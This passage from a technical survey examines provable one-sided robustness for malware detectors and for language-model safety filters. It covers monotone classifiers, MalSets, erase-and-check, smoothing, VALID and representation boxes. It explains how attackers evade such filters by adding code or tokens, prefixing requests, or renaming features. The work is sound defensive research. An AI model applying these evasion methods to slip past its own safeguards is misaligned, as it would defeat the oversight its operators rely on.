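The second proposition is a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on transformed features. The new feature can be the detector's own verdict, with 1 for malware and 0 for benign. Because the detector is robust, attackers can only raise this feature. The rule "block if the feature is 1" is monotone and gives the same verdicts as the detector. A designer who wants robustness therefore loses nothing by requiring a monotone classifier, provided that the features are right, but the proof doesn't show how to find good features.

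Gimenez and colleagues tested how much the choice of features matters by comparing two sets for Windows programs. One was EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features. The other had 40 features, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions, which they picked by hand because an attacker without the source code would find them hard to reduce. They trained each model on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign files, and ran eight automated attacks, each lasting up to a minute, on 200 malware files that the model had detected. In the table, robustness is the share of those files that no attack got past the model.

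| Model | AUC, hand-picked | Robustness, hand-picked | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Boosted trees, monotone | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Neural network, monotone | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |

With the hand-picked features, making the boosted trees monotone lowered their AUC by 16 points and stopped attacks on only two more of the 200 files. The ordinary neural network withstood every attack without being monotone. The measured gain in robustness was therefore small for such a loss in AUC, but the comparison leaves out the benefit of a proof. The ordinary trees' 99% robustness was measured against eight particular attacks with a one-minute limit, whereas the monotone models' 100% is proven for any number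 of permitted changes.

On EMBER features, the monotone models were slightly less robust than the ordinary ones. EMBER includes histograms that record each byte value's share of a file's readable text. Attackers can't easily remove the text, but they can add text made of other bytes. This lowers the original bytes' shares, so the first proposition doesn't apply. Added text can't reduce plain counts, so Chistyakov and colleagues included counts in their models.

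### Learning safe features from attacks

Gimenez and colleagues also tried to learn suitable features automatically. If an attacker swaps calls between two equivalent Windows functions, for example, neither function's count is safe alone, but their sum doesn't change. Their system, ERDALT, looks for such combinations by placing a linear layer L in front of a monotone network. If δ is the change that a known attack step makes to the features, training pushes every output of L(δ) to be zero or more. Because L is linear, the effects of successive steps add up:

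$$L(\varphi(P')) - L(\varphi(P)) = L(\delta_1) + \dots + L(\delta_n) \ge 0.$$

If the training examples included every possible δ, and L met the condition for all of them, the detector would be provably robust. Real training sets contain only attacks already collected, so ERDALT's robustness is only empirical. With 1,033 attacked files for training, it reached an AUC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0% on EMBER features, compared with 87.4% and 71.5% for the monotone network without the linear layer.

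A simpler method did better in the same tests. Gimenez and colleagues discarded every feature that any of the example attacks had lowered, then trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. Its AUC was 95.2%, compared with 86.7% for monotone boosted trees on the same features, and both models stopped every attack. However, the random forest is not provably robust, even to the attack steps in the examples, because increasing one of the remaining features might still lower its score.

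### How MalSets works

In the five-feature example, the operator needed another feature to tell malware B from the messaging app. Herzog and colleagues checked how common this situation is among Android apps. When a detector uses only a standard vocabulary of 10,000 features, for 32% of malware there is a benign app with all the same features and more. The share falls to 14% with 100,000 features and to 3% with every available feature.

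These features are text strings that a program extracts from each app, such as the names of permissions, system functions and web addresses. A typical app has about 200. New ones appear constantly, and 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never occurred in the training year. A detector with a fixed vocabulary ignores them all. The detector that Herzog and colleagues built, MalSets, can read any string. It works in four steps:

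1. A general-purpose text encoder from OpenAI turns each string into a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. A small neural network turns each list into 200 numbers, called channels.
3. For each channel, MalSets keeps only the highest value among all the app's strings, which is known as max-pooling.
4. The final layer, or monotone head, computes the harm score as a weighted sum of the 200 highest values, with no negative weights.

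If S is the app's set of strings and h_j(s) is the value of string s in channel j, the score is

$$f(S) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{200} w_j \max_{s \in S} h_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

Adding strings to S can never lower a maximum, and since no weight w_j is negative, it can't lower the score either. The proof doesn't restrict the text encoder or the small network, so their weights can be positive or negative.

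The final layer still has to be monotone. Without that restriction, an attacker can raise the channels that have negative weights, and the strongest attack tested succeeded 96.5% of the time. In an ordinary network, a monotone final layer is not enough. Herzog and colleagues tried one in DeepDrebin, an existing network that reads a fixed list of features, and the same attack succeeded every time. Negative weights in its earlier layers let added features cancel evidence of malware before it reached the final layer.

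### What monotonicity costs on Android

Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malware. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, used the next six months for tuning, and measured its performance over the 30 months to December 2024. Every month, they updated the detectors with correct labels for the 400 apps whose classifications were least certain.

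Five simulated attackers could each insert up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps into a malware sample. The weakest picked pieces at random, while the strongest knew everything about the detector and always picked the piece that lowered its score most.

The table gives each detector's F1 score without attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of blocked apps that are malware). The last column shows how often malware that the ordinary version had detected evaded it under the strongest attack.

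| Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Evasion, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% |
| MalSets, 10,000 features only | 42.9 | 35.0 | 97.1% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% |

No attack got past a monotone detector, as the proof guarantees when attackers can only add code. Of the existing detectors that weren't monotone, all but one let the strongest attack through at least 95.7% of the time. The exception, RAMDA, let it through 64.4% of the time.

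A filter that blocked every app would have an F1 of about 17 on this data, so the fully monotone DeepDrebin, at 13.1, is of no practical use. MalSets did better than 10 of the 12 existing detectors in the comparison even without an attack. But the monotone head reduced its F1 by 20%, not much less than the linear model's 23% loss. Most of MalSets' lead over other monotone detectors comes from starting with a better model.

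It is less clear which part of the design makes that model better. A monotone version with a fixed vocabulary of 100,000 features and no text encoder reached an F1 of 40.5, slightly higher than MalSets. Replacing max-pooling with addition lowered F1 only from 38.4 to 36.3. Because the channels are never negative, the version that uses addition gives each string a weight of zero or more and adds up the weights. The spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked did the same calculation but also had negative weights, which made good words effective.

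Herzog and colleagues publish no false-alarm rates, but they can be roughly estimated from the F1 scores, given that 9.5% of the test apps were malware. If MalSets detected 40% of malware both with and without the monotone head, the head would have raised the false-alarm rate from about 3% to about 7%. If it detected 60%, the rate would have risen from about 9% to about 16%. All of these rates are far too high for a filter that blocks apps without a human check.

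The benefit of monotonicity also depends on how quickly an ordinary detector can adapt. In another test, the strongest attacker altered all the malware, and the detectors could learn from altered apps among the 400 labelled each month. The attack's success rate against the ordinary version of MalSets dropped to 24.5%, and that version's F1 was 36.7, compared with 38.4 for the monotone version. A more careful attacker kept adding code until the detector was so confident an app was benign that the app wouldn't be selected for labelling. The ordinary version's F1 then fell to 30.3. For an operator who retrains every month, the monotone head raises F1 by 2 to 8 points if every malware author attacks this way, and lowers it by 10 points if none do.

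### Keeping some benign evidence

A designer can prove monotonicity for all possible inputs at once. Three of the researchers behind the certified PDF filters later co-wrote *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021). The paper argues that certificates for individual test inputs are too weak for security, because attackers keep producing inputs unlike the test data. It defines five "global" properties, including monotonicity, that must hold for every input.

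The most relevant to one-sided certification is their high-confidence property. It concerns low-cost features, which an attacker can change freely in either direction, such as the number of hashtags in a spammer's tweets. Let c(x) be the filter's confidence that x is harmful. The property requires that

$$c(x) \ge 0.98 \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{the filter blocks } x'$$

for every x′ that differs from x only in low-cost features. It places no condition on benign verdicts. Low-cost features can still influence borderline cases, where they may prevent false alarms, but they can't overturn a confident harmful verdict. On the usual logistic scale, 98% confidence corresponds to a score about 3.9 above the threshold. It is therefore enough to ensure that changes to low-cost features never lower the score by more than 3.9, and Chen and colleagues trained their filters to meet this stricter condition.

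The filters consist of if-then rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. After each round of training, a solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates the property. If it finds one, the next round must correct the violation. If it proves that no such pair exists, the property holds for every input. Training took between 25 minutes and three days, compared with one minute for ordinary boosted trees.

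Chen and colleagues tested the method on websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers, on Twitter spam accounts and on spam links. Each cell shows the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Task | Ordinary boosted trees | Monotone boosted trees | High-confidence property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining websites | 100%, 0.3% | 99.8%, 0.3% | 100%, 0.3% |
| Spam accounts | 87.0%, 2.3% | 86.7%, 2.7% | 86.1%, 2.6% |
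| Spam links | 99.0%, 1.5% | 99.4%, 1.7% | 97.6%, 5.4% |

Monotonicity hurt performance far less here than on Android, partly because it applied to fewer features. Only 6 of the 15 features for spam accounts had to be monotone, and two of those, including the number of followers, could lower the score. Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum and found that prices rise with the number of followers, so a spammer has to pay for this kind of benign evidence.

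The high-confidence property more than tripled false alarms in spam link detection, but without the low-cost features, boosted trees detected only 79.9% of spam links. For both Twitter tasks, the guarantee assumes that the attacker changes just one low-cost feature, and it covers only spam that the filter detects with at least 98% confidence. The detection rates in the table include less confident detections, so the certified detection rates may be much lower.

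Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, object that global properties are "overly conservative" because they ignore which inputs are likely to occur. They mainly criticize stability, another of the five properties, which limits how far changing a feature can move the score in either direction. They argue that requiring stability for all inputs often amounts to not using the feature at all, and point out that in the 2021 tests, only models that Chen and colleagues had trained for stability provably had it.

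That evidence shows that stability is rare, but not that enforcing it greatly reduces accuracy. When Chen and colleagues enforced it on spam accounts, detection fell by only one percentage point, and false alarms also fell slightly. The objection is stronger for spam links, where detection fell from 99.0% to 92.9% and false alarms rose from 1.5% to 3.3%. It applies less to the high-confidence property, which restricts drops in the score only when the classifier is confident that the original input is harmful.

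Calzavara and colleagues propose an intermediate property called resilience, which requires a filter to be robust at each test input and to give stable verdicts at all inputs close to it. In one of their tests on breast cancer data, a set of seven decision trees was robust on 95.6% of test inputs, but the researchers could prove resilience on only 87.4%. Checking resilience therefore exposes some weaknesses that ordinary certificates miss, but it gives no assurance about inputs far from the test data, which an attacker is free to use.

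### Removing and disguising harmful features

An attacker can still defeat a monotone filter by removing or disguising the features that raise its score. None of the five attackers in the MalSets tests could do this, so their failure doesn't show how MalSets would fare against attackers who can. Herzog and colleagues say that how to remove harmful features without breaking the malware is an open problem.

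A packer compresses or encrypts a program, hiding many of its features at once until it runs, so a filter that only inspects the file may find little to detect. Incer and colleagues therefore counted the use of a packer as a suspicious feature. This works against packed malware, but it also raises the score of any legitimate program whose developer used a packer.

MalSets may be easier to defeat by renaming. Each of its 200 channels takes its value from a single string, so at most 200 strings determine an app's score, and an attacker who has the model can identify them. Some may be web addresses or names that the malware's author chose and can change without affecting what the malware does. Incer and colleagues left such features out of their detector. If MalSets left them out too, it would have fewer ways to tell malware from benign apps, and more malware would end up in the position of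 malware B.

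## One-sided guarantees for language-model filters

Monotone detectors suit malware because adding code to a malicious program doesn't make it harmless, but adding words to a harmful request can change it into a harmless one. If someone puts "How do I report a person who is planning to" in front of the description of a crime, a chatbot should answer the question. A monotone filter that blocks the description would also block the question. Filters for language models therefore need other kinds of one-sided guarantee, and researchers have had trouble even defining which changes such a guarantee should cover.

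### Why text is hard to certify

Two images that are close enough together look the same to a person, but no measure of distance between texts ensures that close texts have the same meaning. Researchers often count changed tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. But replacing "hack" with "log" makes a request to hack into a company's network harmless, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. The set of prompts within a few token changes of a harmful one therefore includes harmless prompts and leaves out many harmful ones.

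In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) estimated how few changes make a harmful request harmless. They examined 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, and judged that the harmful meaning depended on about three tokens on average. If three changes make a request harmless, a filter with a certified radius of three or more for that request must also block the harmless version, which is a false alarm.

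The depth of language models is another obstacle, because interval bounds get looser at every layer. If each layer only doubled the width of the ranges, the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, would widen them by a factor of about four billion. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that tighter methods have the same problem, because their errors build up across the attention layers, where tokens influence each other.

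### The neighbourhood rule

One method gives a guarantee without looking inside the network. Take any existing filter as the base filter, and let A(x) be the set of prompts that the attacker can make from x, including x itself. The neighbourhood of x contains everything the attacker could have started from:

$$N(x) = \{x' : x \in A(x')\}.$$

The neighbourhood rule blocks x if the base filter flags any prompt in N(x). Suppose the base filter flags a harmful prompt x′ and the attacker turns it into x. Then x′ is in N(x), so the rule blocks x.

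Every harmful prompt that the base filter detects is therefore certified, so the certified detection rate is at least the base filter's detection rate on unaltered prompts, however many changes the attacker can make. But the rule also blocks more benign prompts, because it blocks any prompt with a neighbour that the base filter flags. If the base filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of neighbours independently, the rule would pass 98% of benign prompts with 20 neighbours but only 37% of those with 1,000. Real neighbours resemble each other, so the errors are correlated and the rule blocks fewer benign prompts than this.

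Any filter that certifies all of the base filter's harmful verdicts must block every prompt that this rule blocks, because the attacker could have made each of them from a flagged prompt. A designer can therefore reduce false alarms only by assuming a weaker attacker or by improving the base filter's verdicts on neighbouring prompts.

The best-known example of the rule is erase-and-check, from Kumar and colleagues. It assumes that the attacker can add up to a fixed number of tokens. The filter deletes up to that many tokens in every way that could undo the attack and checks each resulting prompt, one of which must be the original. A base filter built on DistilBERT, a small language model, detected all 120 harmful test prompts, and one built on Llama 2 detected 92% of 520. When the attacker could add tokens only at the end of a prompt, the two filters passed at least 98% and 97% of benign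 prompts, respectively. ChatGPT had written these benign prompts, so they may be easier to classify than real traffic. The DistilBERT filter had also trained on shortened benign prompts, so it had learned not to flag fragments. When the attacker could add up to six tokens anywhere, it passed 119 of 120 benign prompts, even though a 20-token prompt has 60,460 versions with up to six tokens missing. Its errors on these versions must therefore overlap heavily. However, checking a prompt took 28 seconds on average.

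### Smoothing with a very low threshold

Kumar and colleagues report that erase-and-check gives much better certificates than randomized smoothing. Chen and colleagues got better results from smoothing by lowering the vote threshold. Huang and colleagues had also lowered the threshold for malware, but by much less.

In one version of their method, the filter makes many copies of a prompt and masks each token of each copy with probability β. A language model fills in the gaps, and a detector judges the result. If the attacker changes d tokens, the masks hide all of the changes with probability β^d. By the same argument as for randomly deleted bytes, a prompt with a share p of harmful votes stays blocked as long as

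$$p - (1 - \beta^d) \ge t.$$

With β at 0.1, changing a single token can reduce the harmful vote by 90 percentage points, so at a threshold of 50% the filter can't certify anything, even if the detector flags every copy. The table shows the effect of lowering the threshold. The averages cover three detectors on the 50 AdvBench requests, and the middle column is calculated from the formula.

| Vote threshold | Largest radius possible, tokens | Average certified radius, tokens |
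|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.15 |
| 0.01% | 3 | 1.39 |
| 0.0046% | 4 | 1.64 |

With Llama-3-8B as the detector, masking more of the prompt reduced the average radius from 1.82 tokens at β = 0.1 to 0.94 at β = 0.5. Huang and colleagues could delete 99.5% of a program's bytes because evidence of malware is spread over many of them. In a short request, all of the harm is in a few words, so masking them removes the evidence. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, which spreads the evidence out, the average radius at β = 0.25 rose from 1.4 to 6.8 tokens.

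At the lowest threshold, the filter blocks a prompt if as few as one in 22,000 garbled copies looks harmful. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold using benign prompts from MTBench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and told the detector to treat unclear cases as safe. They say this calibration doesn't give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. A benign prompt passes only if the detector almost never misjudges its copies, and nobody has shown how often benign prompts in ordinary traffic meet that condition.

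The low threshold also makes the filter slow. If exactly one copy in 22,000 looks harmful, the filter needs about 100,000 copies for a 99% chance of finding at least one harmful-looking copy. It would have to process this many for every prompt it passes, because it can't stop early when the first copies look benign. Chen and colleagues used a million copies to certify each harmful prompt, and their full set of tests took about two weeks on eight data-centre processors.

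Some of these certificates are also larger than an operator should want. The Llama-3-8B detector's certified radius averaged 2.76 tokens when GPT-4o filled in the masked words, but the researchers estimate that a radius that never includes a harmless prompt would average 2.12. So for at least some requests, the filter provably blocks versions that the researchers consider harmless.

### Limiting the answer for every possible prompt

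A filter that judges a chatbot's answer doesn't need a measure of distance between prompts. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, want to stop a chatbot built for one subject, such as health advice, from giving forbidden answers on others. Their guarantee holds for all possible prompts.

The method, VALID, uses two models. A capable general model proposes an answer y to a prompt x, with probability L(y|x). A small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subject, gives the same answer a probability G(y) without seeing the prompt, so the attacker can't influence it. If y is N tokens long, the filter accepts it only if

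$$L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\,G(y),$$

where k is a limit that the operator chooses. If the filter rejects T proposals in a row, the chatbot declines to answer.

Since T attempts produce y with a probability of at most T × L(y|x), and the filter accepts y only when the inequality holds, the chance that the chatbot gives this answer is at most

$$T \cdot 2^{kN}\,G(y)$$

for any prompt whatsoever. Suppose k is 2, so the general model can give an answer up to four times the guide's probability per token. For a 20-token answer about tax fraud, the guide might give each token a probability of 0.01. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the general model almost certain to give this answer, the filter rejects it. To get the answer accepted, the attacker needs a prompt under which the general model gives it a probability of at most 0.04 per token, or about 10⁻²⁸ for the whole answer.

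Lowering k tightens the guarantee but can also make the filter reject good on-topic answers. Suppose the general model gives each token of a good medical answer a probability of 0.1 and the guide gives it 0.05. The ratio is 2 and the filter accepts the answer, but it would reject it if k were below 1. Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computing news and medical questions, and report tight bounds with little extra refusal.

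The bound applies to one exact answer, but a forbidden answer can be worded in countless ways. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds for every wording is impractical, so they report the largest bound over a sample of forbidden answers. This makes it hard to say how likely the chatbot is to give any forbidden answer at all.

### Boxes around known harmful prompts

Kezins and colleagues avoid both the missing distance and the loose bounds by verifying only the last step of a filter. A transformer filter condenses the whole input into a list of numbers, its final representation x. The last layer computes a weighted sum z of these numbers and converts it into a harm score between 0 and 1:

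$$z = w \cdot x + b, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Kezins and colleagues computed the representations of 10,000 harmful exchanges from ToxiGen, a data set of machine-generated hate speech. They drew a box around them and tested whether every point in the box scores above the threshold. No search is necessary, because the score rises whenever z rises and the lowest z follows from the interval calculation for a single neuron. The worst point is the corner where each number with a positive weight takes its lowest value, l, and each number with a negative weight takes its highest, u:

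$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b.$$

The answer is exact, and computing it takes one pass through the list.

Suppose the representation has only two numbers, the last layer computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5. The filter has seen four harmful prompts, all of which it blocks:

| Point | z | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt at (1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Prompt at (1.75, 1.25) | 1.75 | 0.85 |
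| Prompt at (2.25, 0.75) | 3.25 | 0.96 |
| Prompt at (3, 2) | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Worst corner of an upright box, (1, 2) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Worst corner of a tilted box, (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The smallest upright box around the prompts runs from 1 to 3 in the first number and from 0 to 2 in the second. Its worst corner scores 0.38, so the box fails the test, though no known prompt lies near that corner. The four prompts lie roughly along a diagonal, so a box turned 45 degrees fits them more closely. Its worst corner scores 0.68, which passes. Kezins and colleagues similarly rotate their boxes to line up with the directions in which the representations vary most. They also tried sorting the representations into clusters and drawing a box around each.

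If a fifth harmful prompt sits at (0.5, 1), where the score is 0.38, every box that contains it fails, however tightly it fits.

### Why the boxes failed

Kezins and colleagues trained three filters on a separate safety data set, using the older language models BERT and GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. They tested each filter at two thresholds. The first gave the best balance between misses and false alarms on 100 harmful and 100 benign test prompts, and the second was the lowest score among those harmful prompts. The two thresholds were the same for Llama.

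Every test failed because, for each filter and threshold, and with one box or several, at least one box contained a point that the filter would pass. That point need not correspond to any real prompt, since nobody can convert a representation back into text.

But any single region containing all 10,000 harmful exchanges would have failed, whatever its shape, because some of the exchanges already scored below the thresholds. BERT's lowest score was 0.070 against a lower threshold of 0.13, GPT-2's was 0.002 against 0.15, and Llama's was 0.003 against 0.80. The filters missed these exchanges with no attacker involved, so the failures are not evidence about resistance to attack. The same misses may explain the failures with several boxes, but the clustering method can leave isolated points out of every cluster, and Kezins and colleagues don't report whether it left out the low-scoring exchanges.

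Some of the labels are also debatable. In both low-scoring examples that Kezins and colleagues print, the user's message is a list of insulting stereotypes and the model's reply is mostly incoherent. A filter that scores whole exchanges might reasonably rate these lower than a detailed answer to a dangerous question.

Even a box that passed might not cover many new harmful prompts. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 of the exchanges and checked how many of the remaining 100 fell inside. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of them, but it also contained many benign prompts, which a filter that blocked everything in the box would block too. Llama's single box contained only 23%. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads its representations of harm more widely.

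Part of the difference comes from the number of axes. A new point from the same source has a 2 in 9,901 chance of setting a new high or low along any one axis. Llama's representation has 4,096 axes, so if they varied independently, only about 44% of new points would land inside the box. With 768 axes, as in the basic versions of BERT and GPT-2, about 86% would. Llama's low figure is therefore weaker evidence about how the model represents harm than it first appears.

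### Probabilities instead of worst cases

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with Gaussian mixtures, which describe the harmful representations as one or more overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The last layer turns each cloud into an ordinary bell curve of z values. If cloud c has weight π_c and its z values have mean m_c and standard deviation v_c, the share of the mixture that scores above a threshold t is

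$$\sum_c \pi_c\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{t}{1-t} - m_c}{v_c}\right)\right].$$

This share is called the certified coverage. It is a probability, so a filter can have high coverage and still miss known harmful prompts. In the two-number example, the first four prompts have a mean z of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.88, so the coverage is 99.8%. Adding the fifth prompt lowers the mean to 1.9 and raises the standard deviation to 1.44, which reduces the coverage to 91%. The filter actually blocks only four of the five prompts, or 80%.

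For BERT, Kezins and colleagues used a single cloud, so the calculation amounts to fitting a bell curve to the z values of the known harmful exchanges. Counting how many of those exchanges score above the threshold would be simpler and more accurate.

An attacker also isn't limited to drawing at random from this distribution. The boxes and clouds are based on where the representations of known harmful inputs lie, rather than on what an attacker can do to an input, as a usual certificate would be. An attacker might therefore succeed by moving a prompt's representation outside these regions, and the method can't rule this out because it doesn't verify the layers that compute the representation.

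### What higher coverage costs benign prompts

Kezins and colleagues report accuracy and detection rates for both thresholds, which is enough to work out how many of the 100 benign prompts each filter let through.

| Filter | Threshold | Harmful prompts detected | Certified coverage | Benign prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 55% | 94 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 100% | 41 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 90% | 75 |
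| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 98% | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 80% | 97 |

Lowering BERT's threshold raised its coverage from 55% to 100% and its false-alarm rate from 6% to 59%. Doing the same for GPT-2 raised its coverage by only eight points and its false-alarm rate from 25% to 83%. At the lower threshold, both filters flag most harmless prompts, which makes them impractical for a chatbot.

BERT's 100% is also rounded. The cumulative probability under a bell curve never reaches 100% at any finite value, and at least one of the 10,000 harmful exchanges scored 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13.

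At the higher thresholds, the coverage figures don't match the detection rates well. BERT detected 86 of the 100 harmful test prompts, but its coverage was 55%. Llama detected all 100, but its coverage was 80%. Either the test prompts were easier than the 10,000 exchanges or the bell curves fit the scores badly. GPT-2's coverage was higher than its detection rate. A true certified detection rate can't exceed the detection rate on the same prompts, although here the difference could be due to chance.

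Llama passed far more benign prompts than the others because it separates the two classes much better. It scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random benign one 99.4% of the time, compared with 95.6% for BERT and 82.3% for GPT-2. Improving the model therefore helped more benign prompts pass than any choice of threshold did, and Herzog and colleagues found the same pattern with Android malware. But Llama's result doesn't show how many benign prompts would pass at full coverage, because Kezins and colleagues didn't test it below a threshold of 0.80.

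All these pass rates are rough. With 100 prompts, a measured rate of 97% is consistent with a true rate from about 91% to 99%. Kezins and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same prompts, so results on new prompts would probably be somewhat worse.

### False alarms in filters without certificates

The filters that companies use in practice have no certificates, and a certified filter would have to compete with their false-alarm rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's first system on 5,000 conversations sampled from the company's Claude chatbot. The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points over the unguarded chatbot, or about 19 conversations. When choosing the thresholds, the researchers allowed up to 0.5 percentage points of extra false alarms on longer conversations from WildChat, but up to 5% on single questions.

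Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems, which refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. Their final version, with a refusal rate of 0.05%, ran in the background for a month. These figures count all refusals, including correct ones, so the share of benign requests refused is at most slightly higher.

Open filters do much worse on public benchmarks than Anthropic's do on ordinary traffic, but the rates aren't comparable because benchmarks contain many more borderline prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes two filters that anyone can download. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the smaller one has a false-alarm rate of 4.3% and misses 9.5% of harmful prompts. The larger one has a false-alarm rate of 3.5%.

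| Filter | Tested on | Benign inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check with DistilBERT, additions at the end | 120 prompts written by ChatGPT | Up to 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B filter of Kezins and colleagues | 100 prompts from ToxiGen | 3% |
| *HaloGuard 1.0*, larger version | Seven public benchmarks | 3.5% |
| Final system of Cunningham and colleagues | One month of Claude traffic | About 0.05% at most |

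On a service with a million benign requests a day, a 2% false-alarm rate would wrongly block 20,000 requests a day, compared with about 500 at 0.05%. The tests of certified filters are too small to detect rates as low as 0.05%. Even if a filter blocked none of 120 benign prompts, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.5%. To be 95% confident of a rate below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

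Escalating flagged prompts to a second classifier, rather than refusing them outright, could make a higher false-positive rate tolerable. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, a first classifier that uses very little compute sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger one, which helps decide what to refuse. An operator could use a certified filter as the first stage. But if an uncertified second stage can approve a prompt that the filter flagged, the certificate no longer covers the final verdict.

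The neighbourhood rule might do better with a more accurate base filter. Suppose a prompt filter wrongly flags 0.05% of benign prompts, and flags shortened versions no more often than complete ones. Covering as many as 20 tokens added at the end takes 21 checks per prompt, so the rule would block at most 21 × 0.05%, or about 1%, of benign prompts. If the errors overlapped as much as they seem to in Kumar and colleagues' tests, the rate could be much closer to 0.05%. Nobody has published a test of this on production traffic.
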